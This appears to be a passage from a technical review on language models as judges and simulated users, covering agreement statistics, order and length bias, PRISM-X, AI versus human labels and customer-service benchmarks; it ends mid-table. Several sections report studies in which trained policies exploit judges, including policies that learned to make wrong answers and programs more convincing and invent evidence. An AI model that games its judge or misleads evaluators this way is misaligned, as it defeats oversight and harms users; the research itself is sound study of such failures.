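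At least two people should judge every pair, and preferably three. Some pairs should go back to the same person after a few days to measure self-consistency. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had people rate how similar two responses were, and reversed the order of the responses when a pair was repeated. Reversing the order in a preference test prevents someone who always clicks the left-hand answer from looking consistent. The study also included pairs of identical responses to check attention, and 46 of 48 ratings of these pairs were the highest possible.

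### Correcting agreement for chance

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which the judge and a person give the same answer. It is hard to interpret alone, because two people who toss coins also agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both gave each answer as often as they do but assigned their answers to the pairs at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

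Suppose a judge and a person agree on 80 of 100 pairs. If each picks the new policy's answer half the time, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.6. If each picks it 90% of the time, chance agreement is $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ and kappa is about −0.1. In the second case, the judge matches the person's overall preference for the new policy but fails to identify the pairs where the person prefers the other answer.

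This happens with real data too. In Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, three people sorted political texts by topic. They agreed on 88% of texts for fiscal policy and 90% for commercial issues. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that allows more than two raters, was 0.73 for fiscal policy but only 0.37 for commercial issues, which few of the texts mentioned.

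How ties are counted can change a judge's measured agreement with people even more than correcting for chance does. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 language models as judges in *Reliability without Validity*. On the questions from Zheng and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.51, and a raw agreement of 85%. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but the raw figure leaves out pairs that people called ties, while the kappa apparently includes them. With three possible answers and chance agreement of one third, a kappa of 0.51 corresponds to raw agreement of about 67%. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the same model had a raw agreement of 96% and a kappa of 0.90, roughly the difference that chance alone would produce.

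A report on a judge should include its agreement with people, both with and without ties, and how often the judge and people picked opposite winners. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 compared research proposals and gave the same answer as people only 64% and 65% of the time, respectively. They picked the opposite winner in just 10% and 7% of cases. In the rest, either the model or the people called a tie, but not both.

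### Human agreement as a ceiling

*GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, had experts compare documents and other products from their own occupations. Each comparison took over an hour. An automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, nearly as often as the experts agreed with each other (71%).

For a judge that imitates individuals, the comparable figure is self-consistency, or how often a person makes the same choice again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to each of their own past questions, one written with access to personal details about them and one without. Ten people repeated 75 of these comparisons three days later and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when their first preference was strong and 59% when it was slight.

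A judge can exceed these ceilings. Suppose a person has a settled preference but departs from it at random 20% of the time. Two of that person's answers match when both follow the preference or both depart from it, which happens $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of the time. A judge that always gave the settled preference would match 80% of the answers. Similarly, a judge that stays closer to the common view than a typical person does can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, as GPT-4 did by a small margin in *AlpacaFarm*.

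The judge and the people must also be compared with the same target. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, had five language models and three people score answers in eight Indian languages. The models' scores for whether an answer met the requirements of the task had an average correlation of 0.42 with a single person's, while two people's scores had a correlation of 0.47. The models' correlation rose to 0.52 when the researchers compared them with the average of all three people. This doesn't show that the models were better than people, because averaging removes some of the noise in individual scores and so makes the target easier to match.

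A simulated judge can be tested by leaving one person out and comparing both that person and the judge with the remaining people. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) did this with 288 people who compared arguments. 84% of the time, the judge matched the rest of the group at least as well as the excluded person did. But two people agreed on only 56% of pairs, barely more than chance, so doing better than a typical person was not difficult.

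### Order, length and self-preference

Overall agreement can hide a bias that affects some outputs more than others. Position bias is the easiest to find, because the experimenter only has to swap the two outputs and ask again. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues did this with pairs of very similar answers. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, and Claude-v1 only 24% of the time. When a model's verdict changed, it had usually chosen whichever answer came first.

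Many newer models do better, but not all. Norman and colleagues measured how far the first-listed answer's win rate was from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. Yet Qwen almost always made the same choice when they repeated a question. Repeatability is therefore weak evidence of quality, since a judge that always picks the first answer is perfectly repeatable.

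The bias also depends on the task. Norman and colleagues found a difference of only 4.1 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. But *BayesJudge* (2026) used the same model to compare summaries and found 908 pairs where swapping the order affected its verdict. The model chose the summary shown second both times in 794 of those pairs, and the summary shown first both times in only one. Even if a published benchmark reports a low figure, an experiment's own outputs still need a swap test.

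One remedy for order bias is to judge each pair in both orders and keep only the verdicts that agree, as Tu and colleagues did. Choosing the order at random requires fewer judgments and removes the bias from averages over many pairs, but it leaves errors in individual labels, which add noise to training.

To test for length bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a list and padded each with a reworded copy of the list. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 9% of the time. By 2026 length bias had largely disappeared on one standard test, where the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length was about 0.01 or less for all 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested. They used a single prompt, however, and warn against assuming the same for other prompts. People often prefer longer answers too, so a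 judge that ignores length may still predict their choices badly. A judge's preference for length should match people's on the same pairs.

Self-preference is harder to measure, because a model that favours its own answers may be right that they are better. Zheng and colleagues compared win rates under each model judge with win rates under human judges. GPT-4 favoured its own answers by about 10% and Claude-v1 by about 25%, while GPT-3.5 did not favour its own. The researchers considered the data too limited to establish whether the models were biased. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses the combined verdict of three models as the reference, and counts as bias only a judge's preference for its own answers beyond that verdict. An experimenter who already has human judgments can use those as the reference instead. This check matters most when the judge and the policy come from the same model family,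 and the test must include some outputs from a different family.

The wording of the question can also affect the result. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) asked models, including GPT-5.5, about the same preferences in different ways and found that their answers often conflicted. It recommends checking a model's consistency in the intended setting and, where possible, confirming its answers with people.

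### Individuals, groups and whole systems

An overall agreement rate can hide poor agreement with a minority. If a judge agrees with 85% of the answers from a group that makes up four fifths of the sample, and with 60% of those from everyone else, its overall rate is still 80%. Each group whose preferences matter to the experiment needs its own agreement rate, its own human ceiling and enough comparisons to measure both. Mukherjee and colleagues had 300 answers in Hindi but only 60 in Odia. With 60 independent items, an agreement rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

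Kendall's tau is a common measure of how well two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of items that the rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Four systems form six pairs. If a person ranks them A, B, C, D and the judge ranks them B, A, C, D, they agree on five pairs and disagree on one, so tau is $(5-1)/6 = 0.67$. For random rankings, tau averages zero.

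A single ranking of four systems, as in *AlpacaFarm*, is weak evidence, but tau is much more informative when averaged over hundreds of people. The experimenter should also compare the sizes of the gaps between systems, because tau ignores them.

A judge meant to imitate individuals should also be tested without their personal information. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) found that simulations with detailed personal profiles produced preferences very similar to those from simulations of a generic person. If removing the profile hardly changes the judge's accuracy, the judge is predicting an average person's preferences.

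### Evidence that models agree with people

Zheng and colleagues' study did much to establish language models as judges. They wrote a set of 80 two-part questions called MT-Bench and collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. On the first part of each question, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time when ties were excluded, and people agreed with each other 81% of the time. When ties were included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

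The higher figures exclude about a third of the comparisons, including those where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped. The six models also ranged from GPT-4 to a LLaMA model not trained to follow instructions, which made many pairs easy to judge. The study shows that GPT-4 could stand in for an average educated rater when comparing quite different systems. It gives less support for using GPT-4 to decide between two similar policies.

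In broader and more recent work, Nakamura and colleagues repeated text-classification tasks from 14 published political science studies, with 100 texts per study. The three authors and 13 language models, the newest being GPT-5.5, worked independently from the same written instructions. They answered a yes-or-no question about each text, such as whether it used moral rhetoric.

In the seven studies where people agreed most, alpha averaged 0.61 between people and ranged from 0.47 to 0.64 between people and models, excluding the oldest model. In the other seven, it averaged 0.28 between people and ranged from 0.29 to 0.44 between people and models. In both groups, the models therefore agreed with people about as much as another person did. The 165 crowdworkers in the study agreed with the authors less than the models did.

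The models also matched people less often on texts that people disagreed about. In the first group of studies, the models matched the third author 89% of the time on average when the other two authors agreed on a text, and 66% when those two disagreed. Clearer instructions helped both people and models. For one task, revised instructions raised alpha between people from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached 0.54 to 0.64. Much of the original disagreement had come from vague instructions, so it would have been wrong to count every mismatch with a person as the model's error.

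The human standard in this study was fairly low. The authors didn't train together or discuss difficult cases, which professional coding teams normally do, and they say that a trained team would probably agree more. More importantly, classifying a text means applying someone else's rule, so better instructions can bring everyone closer to the same answer, whereas two people may disagree about which of two answers they like even when the question is clear. The study is good evidence for judges that check outputs against a written standard, but it provides little evidence about whether a model can predict what a particular person will like.

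### PRISM-X: 530 people and their imitations

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested that ability directly by running the same experiment with people and with simulations of those people. In 2023, some 1,500 people had rated language models for an earlier dataset called PRISM. They had also described themselves and how they wanted an AI system to behave. Two years later, 530 of them, from 52 countries, returned to judge four models:

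- an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion parameters
- the same model trained on everyone's PRISM preferences
- a version trained to adapt to each participant's own preferences
- a Llama model that received a description of the participant in its prompt

Each participant talked to all four models side by side, without knowing which was which, and then ranked them. They did this four times, once each on any subject, their values, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing. They preferred both of the models trained on PRISM data to the ordinary one, and liked the model with the personal prompt least. They rated the personalised model only 1.5 points out of 100 higher than the one trained on everyone's preferences.

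GPT-4o then played each participant, using that person's demographic details and self-descriptions. In one version, it read the person's real conversations and ranked the four models. In the other, it talked with the models itself before ranking them. Removing cases with technical errors left 1,855 rankings from 497 people to compare.

To compare the overall results, they fitted scores to the human and simulated rankings with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to rankings. They also compared each simulated ranking with the real person's. As a ceiling, they checked each person's ranking against the ratings that person had given the same four models:

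| | Correlation of overall scores | Tau for individuals | Favourite model identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reading the person's conversations | 0.99 | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o, holding its own conversations | 0.98 | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| The person's own ratings | – | 0.57 | 68.8% |
| Random ranking | – | 0 | 25% |

The correlations are high but rest on only four models. The version with the higher correlation also swapped the top two. The error is minor because the human rankings did not clearly separate those two either, but anyone using the simulation to find out whether personalisation is worth the effort would have got the wrong answer.

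For individuals, a tau of 0.22 means that GPT-4o put about 61% of pairs in the same order as the person, and 0.11 means about 56%. A tau of 0.57 means about 79%. Participants picked the personalised model in 31.8% of their first choices, which they made after one message. Always guessing that model would therefore have identified about as many favourites as GPT-4o did when it held its own conversations.

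The ceiling may be too high, because people gave the ratings and rankings in the same session and could remember their opinions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 68% of their choices after three days, which corresponds to a tau of 0.36. The tasks differ, but that lower ceiling is still well above GPT-4o's result. Self-consistency is also a stricter standard than the one in MT-Bench, where GPT-4 only had to agree with people as well as another person would.

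### How the simulated conversations differed

GPT-4o had a strong position bias. When it held its own conversations, it ranked the model listed first as the best 44.9% of the time and the model listed last 7.2% of the time. When it read people's conversations, the figures were 33.8% and 15.0%. People ranked the model in each position as the best close to the expected 25% of the time, with a slight preference for the last, at 28.6%.

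The simulated participants also tended to raise standard debates such as remote work and universal basic income, while real people brought up abortion, the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, immigration and recent news, including events after GPT-4o's training data ended. Conversations from different simulated participants were much more alike than those from different real people, especially on emotional wellbeing, where real conversations varied most. Giving GPT-4o the person's real opening message did not make its rankings noticeably more accurate.

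The researchers used GPT-5.4 to score participants' writing from 1 to 10. Real people averaged 7.3 for natural, informal language, and simulated participants averaged 2.3. For flattery and easy agreement, real people averaged 1.2 and simulated participants 3.4. Because of these differences, the models under test gave simulated participants more opinionated, specific and flattering answers, so the simulation was judging behaviour that real users would not have seen.

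When a real participant flattered the model more, the model tended to flatter more in its next message, and vice versa. With simulated participants, the model became less flattering after the participant flattered it. A researcher who used this simulation to study whether flattery escalates in long conversations would have found the opposite of what happened with people. GPT-5.4's scores are themselves simulated judgements, but the gaps are large, and the findings on topics and position don't depend on those scores.

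### Why both findings can hold

GPT-4o could rank the models well while predicting individual preferences badly because independent errors cancel in an average. Suppose 60% of people prefer model X to model Y, and a simulated judge identifies each person's preference correctly 70% of the time, whichever model that person prefers. The judge then picks X in $0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 54\%$ of cases. With 1,855 comparisons, the margin of error is about 2 points, so the judge clearly ranks X first. But it is wrong about 30% of the people and shrinks the gap between the models from 20 points to 8.

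*Beyond the Surface* reports 100 comparisons between a large and a small Llama model. The large model's win rate was 66% according to the combined verdict of three model judges and 63% according to people. The judges and people disagreed on 26 of the 100 comparisons, but the disagreements went both ways and nearly cancelled out.

A bias shared across verdicts doesn't average out. Suppose the judge in the first example also favors long answers more than people do, and Y's answers are longer, which moves 10% of all verdicts from X to Y. X's share then falls from 54% to 44%, which reverses the ranking, and further comparisons only make the wrong result look more certain.

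The simulated judge's biases happened to do little damage to the overall ranking in *PRISM-X*. Kirk and colleagues showed the four models in random order, so position bias hurt each of them equally often. GPT-4o also favored longer and more flattering answers about as much as people did, so these preferences did not distort the comparison. The simulation might do much worse on models that differ in a trait that it weights differently than people do. For example, real people gave more credit than the simulated participants did for friendliness that treats the user as a companion.

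Adding more simulated judges doesn't correct a bias they share. In Mukherjee and colleagues' study, models judged two subjective questions, whether an answer was well written and whether it contained invented claims. The models agreed with each other about as well as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% and 66% of the level people reached with each other. Averaging the models moved the result toward their common view rather than the human one. On whether the answer met the task's requirements, which is easier to check, agreement with people reached 88% of the human level. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of preferences about advertising in AI answers, also found that a majority vote of eight models predicted people's preferences less well than one small model trained on human preferences.

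### What newer models change

GPT-4o dates from May 2024 and is far behind the best models of late 2026. Kirk and colleagues say they tested a common but fairly simple way of simulating people, and that better methods already exist. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of their experiment with a newer model as the simulated user.

Norman and colleagues' results suggest that newer models are likely to help more with judging correctness than with predicting preferences. On JudgeBench, where the judge must pick the objectively correct answer from two, kappa rose from 0.31 for GPT-4o to 0.61 for GPT-5.4 and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. On MT-Bench, where the judge's choices are compared with people's preferences, the same three models scored 0.45, 0.46 and 0.49. The people in MT-Bench agreed with each other 63% of the time with ties included, which corresponds to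 a kappa of about 0.45 if chance agreement is one third. GPT-4o had therefore already matched the level of agreement between people, so a better model had little room to improve.

Simulated judges have more room for improvement at predicting one person's preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a prompted judge that could see the participant's personal details predicted strong preferences correctly 59.6% of the time, while a reward model trained on other participants' choices reached 72.8%. People repeated their own strong preferences 74% of the time, so random human error can't explain most of the prompted judge's shortfall. Automatic judges were far more likely than the participants to choose answers that used personal details, and this shared bias explains part of the shortfall.

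Researchers can repeat half of *PRISM-X* without recruiting anyone. Kirk and colleagues are releasing both the human and the simulated conversations and rankings, so a newer model can read the same conversations and rank the same four models. Researchers could then compare its tau for individuals with GPT-4o's 0.22.

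## Checking with people what was trained or tested on simulated judges

Liu and colleagues ask how well an AI judge matches people and how its bias affects the policy that learns from it. Comparing the judge with people on a fixed set of outputs answers only the first question. Once a policy trains against the judge, its outputs change, and it tends to produce more of those that the judge overrates.

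### How training magnifies a small error

Suppose a language model gives three kinds of answer. The judge and people both score plain answers 0 and good answers 1. Bluffs, which are confident answers with invented sources, get 3 from the judge but −1 from people. Before training, 70% of the answers are plain, 29% are good and 1% are bluffs.

The best policy under a KL penalty of size $\tau$ weights each answer by $e^{r/\tau}$ before rescaling, with the judge's score as $r$. At $\tau = 1$, the weight of good answers grows from 0.29 to 0.79 and that of bluffs from 0.01 to 0.20, while plain answers stay at 0.70. A smaller penalty lets training go further:

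| Policy | Plain | Good | Bluffs | Judge's average score | People's average score | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0.32 | 0.28 | 95% |
| $\tau = 1$ | 41% | 47% | 12% | 0.82 | 0.35 | 65% |
| $\tau = 0.5$ | 10% | 31% | 59% | 2.07 | −0.28 | 12% |

The last column shows how often the judge and people prefer the same answer when a pair from the policy contains two different kinds of answer. The judge's scoring rule never changes. People benefit at first because good answers also become more common, but then bluffs take over, and the policy ends up worse than it began. Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall with their gold model. The initial agreement of 95% gave little warning of the decline because only 2% of all pairs contained a bluff and another kind of answer.

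Whether a judge overrates or underrates answers therefore matters more than how often it errs. If the judge had underrated a rare kind of good answer, training would have made such answers even rarer, but this would have done little harm while other good answers remained. A judge that makes many such errors can train a better policy than a more accurate judge with one weakness that the policy can exploit.

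*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) makes the same distinction between measuring a judge's bias and optimising against a biased judge. *Echo-N1* (2025) gives an example from training a model to converse like a person. A reward model that ignored context did reasonably well in isolation, but the policy trained on it produced language that sounded natural but neglected logical consistency. In Atari, new policies exploited the frozen reward models in a similar way.

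### AI labels against human labels

Constitutional AI showed in 2022 that AI labels could train an assistant, but did not compare them directly with human labels. Lee, Phatale and colleagues made that comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). Their judge, Google's language model PaLM 2 Large, wrote an explanation comparing two answers and then gave a probability that each was better. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results. They trained reward models and policies from the smallest PaLM 2 model, once with the AI labels and once with existing human labels.

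People then evaluated about 2,000 sets of answers, with three raters for each set:

| Result with human evaluators | Trained on AI labels | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: wins against the starting policy | 71% | 73% |
| The same, corrected for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: wins against the starting policy | 63% | 64% |
| The same, corrected for length | 61% | 61% |
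| Harmless dialogue: answers rated harmless | 88% | 76% |

For comparison, people rated 64% of the starting policy's answers harmless. In head-to-head comparisons with the policy trained on human labels, the policy trained on AI labels won 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful dialogue. This is good evidence that AI labels can replace human labels on these tasks. It is weaker evidence that the two work equally well, because even 2,000 comparisons on one question would leave a margin of error of about 2 points, and the researchers divided their comparisons among several experiments.

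People liked the policies trained with human labels and those trained with AI labels about equally, even though the reward models trained on human labels were more accurate. On summaries, the reward model trained on human labels matched held-out human choices 79.3% of the time, against 74.2% for the one trained on AI labels. On helpful dialogue, the gap was 8 points.

The reward model's accuracy was also misleading when the researchers compared two prompts for the AI judge. The better prompt raised the judge's agreement with people from 76.1% to 78.0% and led to a better policy, but the reward model trained on its labels was less accurate. Lee and colleagues concluded that the real test of a reward model is to train a policy on it and have people judge the result.

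Even a poor judge's labels could improve a policy. The smallest PaLM 2 model agreed with people on only 62.7% of summaries, and in 56% of pairs it chose the same position after the researchers swapped the order. A policy trained on its labels still won 68% of comparisons with the starting policy, or 59% after correction for length. Averaging the labels over both orders presumably turned much of the position bias into near-ties, which have little effect on the policy.

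When this small model scored the policy's answers directly during training, without a separate reward model, people preferred the resulting policy to the earlier version 60% of the time. Lee and colleagues suggest that direct scoring avoids two problems with a reward model, which loses information when it is fitted and relies on early answers. Direct scoring does not remove the judge's own biases.

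The researchers shortlisted four high-reward versions of the policy from each training run, rather than simply taking the one with the highest reward. They then compared the four using another language model's verdicts and read about a dozen examples themselves. Their results therefore cannot show how a run would have ended without these checks.

### When approval rises and correctness does not

People sometimes share a simulated judge's weaknesses, and then asking them does not reveal the problem. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and in the other it wrote a program.

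For the questions, they tried two reward models. The general one was trained on votes from the public comparison site Chatbot Arena, and the specific one on people's verdicts on such arguments. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they built a simulated judge. In a pilot study, people had checked each program by writing 2.4 simple tests on average, so the judge approved any program that passed the two simplest of the about 34 tests for its problem.

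After training, 35 experienced readers judged the answers and 10 students judged the programs, without knowing which policy had written them:

| Training reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
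| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, but the policies had learned to make wrong outputs more convincing. On the questions, their made-up evidence was better and their arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. Their wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so the students had to rely on their own tests, and the programs often passed all of them. In one example, the students accepted a program that passed 27% of the full tests, while they easily found the fault in the starting policy's program, which passed 58%.

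Carelessness does not explain this, since the students spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, correctness improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often. The experiment used 7-billion-parameter models and few evaluators, particularly for programming, but error rates rose for at least 71% of the evaluators in each set-up.

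The two-test judge was excellent by the usual measure, agreement with people. Its verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with people's, close to the 0.63 between one person and another. The full set of tests, which defined correctness, had a correlation of only 0.49 with people's verdicts. The two-test judge agreed more with people, despite being less correct, because it missed many of the same faults they did.

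A researcher who wants to predict what happens when hurried people train a model should use the two-test judge, but a developer who wants working programs should use the full tests. If the developer used the two-test judge and then checked the result by asking students for a ten-minute verdict, the misleading policy would look like an improvement.

The human standard also depends on the conditions under which people judge. In the question task, people had three minutes for a passage that would take most readers about 15. The answers treated as correct came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, and only these are a reasonable guide to the truth. For tone or taste, there may be no standard beyond people's considered preferences, so a developer needs judgments that match those preferences.

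The problem remains when a language model replaces people as the judge. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports that policies trained against language-model judges that had no reference answer also became more persuasive without becoming more accurate. The errors that got past one judge also got past judges from other model families.

### Assistants trained with simulated users

An assistant that asks a good question may look unhelpful until the user answers. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) therefore rewarded each of the assistant's replies for the conversation that followed it. GPT-4o-mini played the user for the next few turns after each candidate reply. A program then scored the conversation for the quality of the result and how engaging it was, minus a penalty for length. Looking two turns ahead balanced benefit and computation well.

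The researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters this way and had 201 people write a blog post, story or personal statement with one of three assistants. Compared with the original Llama model, the trained assistant raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. As the conversation went on, ratings of the original model fell and ratings of the trained assistant rose. Some people complained that the trained assistant asked for information they had already given.

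The simulation had correctly predicted that the trained assistant would do best. It was less reliable about the third assistant, which was the original model with an instruction to ask questions. With simulated users, this assistant wrote 12% less text per conversation than the original, which looked like a gain in efficiency. Real people took about 6% longer with it, because it often asked unnecessary questions. A simulated user loses no time answering a redundant question, so text length was a poor measure of the time a person would spend.

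A more recent experiment left less room for the simulated judge and people to differ. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) took detailed descriptions of images, hid some of the details, and turned the rest into short requests. A simulated user knew the full description but answered only what the assistant asked. The reward was the share of hidden details that appeared in the assistant's final description, so recovering three of five earned 0.6.

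They then ran a preregistered test, with the plan fixed before data collection, on 76 people in 456 sessions. With the trained assistant, people matched the target images significantly better, answered fewer questions and spent less time. An assistant could not have raised this reward by flattering the user, since the judge only checked for specific details. The test with people measured much the same thing as the reward, which probably helped the gain transfer.

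The choice of simulated user can matter too. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) varied only the simulated user between training runs, then judged each simulator by how well the resulting assistant worked with real people. Some simulators were language models told to act as a person, and one had been fine-tuned on real users' messages to chatbots. The fine-tuned simulator produced a better assistant than the role-playing models did. Adding personal profiles to the role-playing models helped but did not close the gap, and using larger ones brought no gain.

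*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) kept the role-playing models and made their behaviour more varied. A program proposed personas that might be terse, sceptical, frustrated or vague, and selected those whose conversations resembled real ones on 19 measures of style and behaviour. Human annotators judged 80.4% of the resulting simulated users to be human, nearly twice the share for the default simulator. Agents trained with these personas had 23% more success with live users than the default baselines. Both studies suggest that simulated users are more useful when they are less agreeable and more like recorded users.

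### Customer service with real customers

Many agent benchmarks use simulated users only for testing, but the choice of user still affects the result. In τ-bench, a user follows written instructions, such as to book a one-way flight, while an agent looks up records and makes changes. A program then checks whether the database is in the required state. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* had 451 people play the user, kept GPT-5.2 as the agent, and compared their conversations with those of 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks.

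The simulated users were too cooperative. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% for people. Simulated users often supplied all the relevant details at once and tended to change course politely when the agent made a mistake. As a result, the agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people but in up to 77.8% with simulated users. At the upper end, the failure rate was almost 40% lower than with people.

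Simulated users also rated the agent too highly. GPT-5.1's ratings were 1.11 points higher than people's for how human the agent seemed, and 0.83 points higher for whether the user would use it again, on scales with only three to five options. When the researchers prompted GPT-5-mini with the differences they had found, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, and people compared with other people scored 92.7.

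Four models fine-tuned to imitate users scored even lower, from 46.9 to 67.2. τ-bench requires a user to follow detailed instructions, which these small models did badly. This may explain the apparent conflict with the result of Suh and colleagues, since a simulator that works well for training in open conversation may be unsuitable for a scripted task.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated users can both underestimate and overestimate how often an agent succeeds with people. They had GPT-4o act as both agent and user, and chose 18 retail tasks from τ-bench that ranged from no successes in five attempts to five. Roughly 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then tried four tasks each with the same agent. US participants succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where the simulation always failed, and 39.0% of the time on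 tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time.

Across the six difficulty levels, simulated success averaged 50% by design, and success with US participants was 45.2%. The overall gap was only 4.8 points because errors at different levels partly cancelled. At each level, the two rates differed by 15.1 points on average.

Some of the error on the hardest tasks may come from how the researchers chose them. An agent that succeeds at a task 20% of the time will still fail it five times in a row in about a third of cases, so a few of the "impossible" tasks were probably just difficult. The selection method cannot easily explain the overestimate at 60%, because GPT-4o's average over all retail tasks was higher, at 67.8%.

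The simulation also represented some people worse than others. Success was 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation's average error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 points for the second. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap in success grew to almost 19 points. Differences between countries were not statistically significant.

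The causes of failure differed as well. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures but 24% of those with real people. Most of the failures with people came from the user, for example through a misunderstanding. A developer who relied on the simulation would spend too much effort on the agent's execution and too little on helping confused customers.

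The database check is an imperfect measure of success. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, people thought that 70.6% of the conversations the check marked as failures had succeeded, and that 33% of those it passed had failed or only partly succeeded. Some of these people may have been wrong, since a customer cannot see the database. But the check also fails acceptable solutions that its designers did not anticipate, so neither the check nor people's judgments can be the only standard.

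These errors may distort rankings of assistants less than they distort success rates, as was the case in *PRISM-X*. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) had 45 people work with three unnamed assistants in a cooking simulator and rank them. The benchmark's scores for interaction quality reflected people's preferences, although simulated users spoke to the assistants much more often than people did. Three assistants are too few to show that the benchmark could separate similar ones.

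### Pushback and reliance

Simulated users can also react to the wrong things. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took 1,777 real chatbot conversations in which the assistant had either challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Several models then wrote the user's next message, and a language model marked whether each message, real or simulated, disputed what the assistant had said:

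| Who wrote the user's reply | Disputed a challenge | Disputed an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |

Real users were more likely to object when the assistant disagreed with them, but Luna objected equally often whether or not the assistant disagreed. Sol and the Claude models came closer to the real difference but objected far too often. The exact rates are uncertain because Huang ran the Claude models on only 200 conversations and no person checked the labels under the study's own definitions.

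Luna mostly reacted to whether the assistant was right. After a challenge, it objected 49% of the time when the assistant's position was judged wrong and 21% when it was judged right. Real users objected 24% and 19% of the time, respectively. Luna sometimes corrected the belief of the user it was playing. Showing it real replies did not help. Telling it to use only what the user appeared to know restored much of the missing difference, mainly because it stopped making these corrections.

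This matters for training an assistant to stand its ground. If the assistant is right in half of its challenges, these rates imply that it is wrong in about 70% of the cases where Luna objects, but in only 55% of those where a real user does. An assistant trained with Luna could learn to treat an objection as strong evidence of a mistake, and then give way too easily when people object. Huang did not train an assistant, so this is a prediction.

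Simulated users may also trust an assistant too much or too little. In an earlier study, 50 people saw the beginning of an AI answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the matter up. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, gave open models similar choices. When the answer to a college mathematics question sounded certain, people relied on it 90% of the time, while one small model did so 5% of the time and another 95%. When the answer sounded doubtful, people's reliance fell to 15%, but the second model's fell only to 83%.

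In a more careful version of the test, the model with the smallest error missed the human rates by 22.5 points on average. Its estimates of how reliance differed between subjects were off by 8.3 points, more than the 4.6-point error from assuming no difference. These models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and only summary figures from the human study were released. Wang and Hu conclude that the models they tested cannot replace people in measuring reliance.

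### Which claims need a human test

Any claim about people, such as that they prefer a policy, finish sooner with it, trust it appropriately or succeed more often, must be tested with people. Human testing matters most for exact rates, small differences and groups whom the simulator may represent badly. An experiment that only compares algorithms under a stated gold model does not need human participants, provided its conclusion mentions the gold model. A claim about correctness needs tests with known answers or review by experts with enough time, and hurried approval cannot replace either.

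The size of the test depends on what it has to show. These figures give an 80% chance of success at 95% confidence if the judgements are independent:

| What the test has to show | Human judgements needed |
|---|---|
| People prefer the new policy, if they choose it 60% of the time | 200 comparisons |
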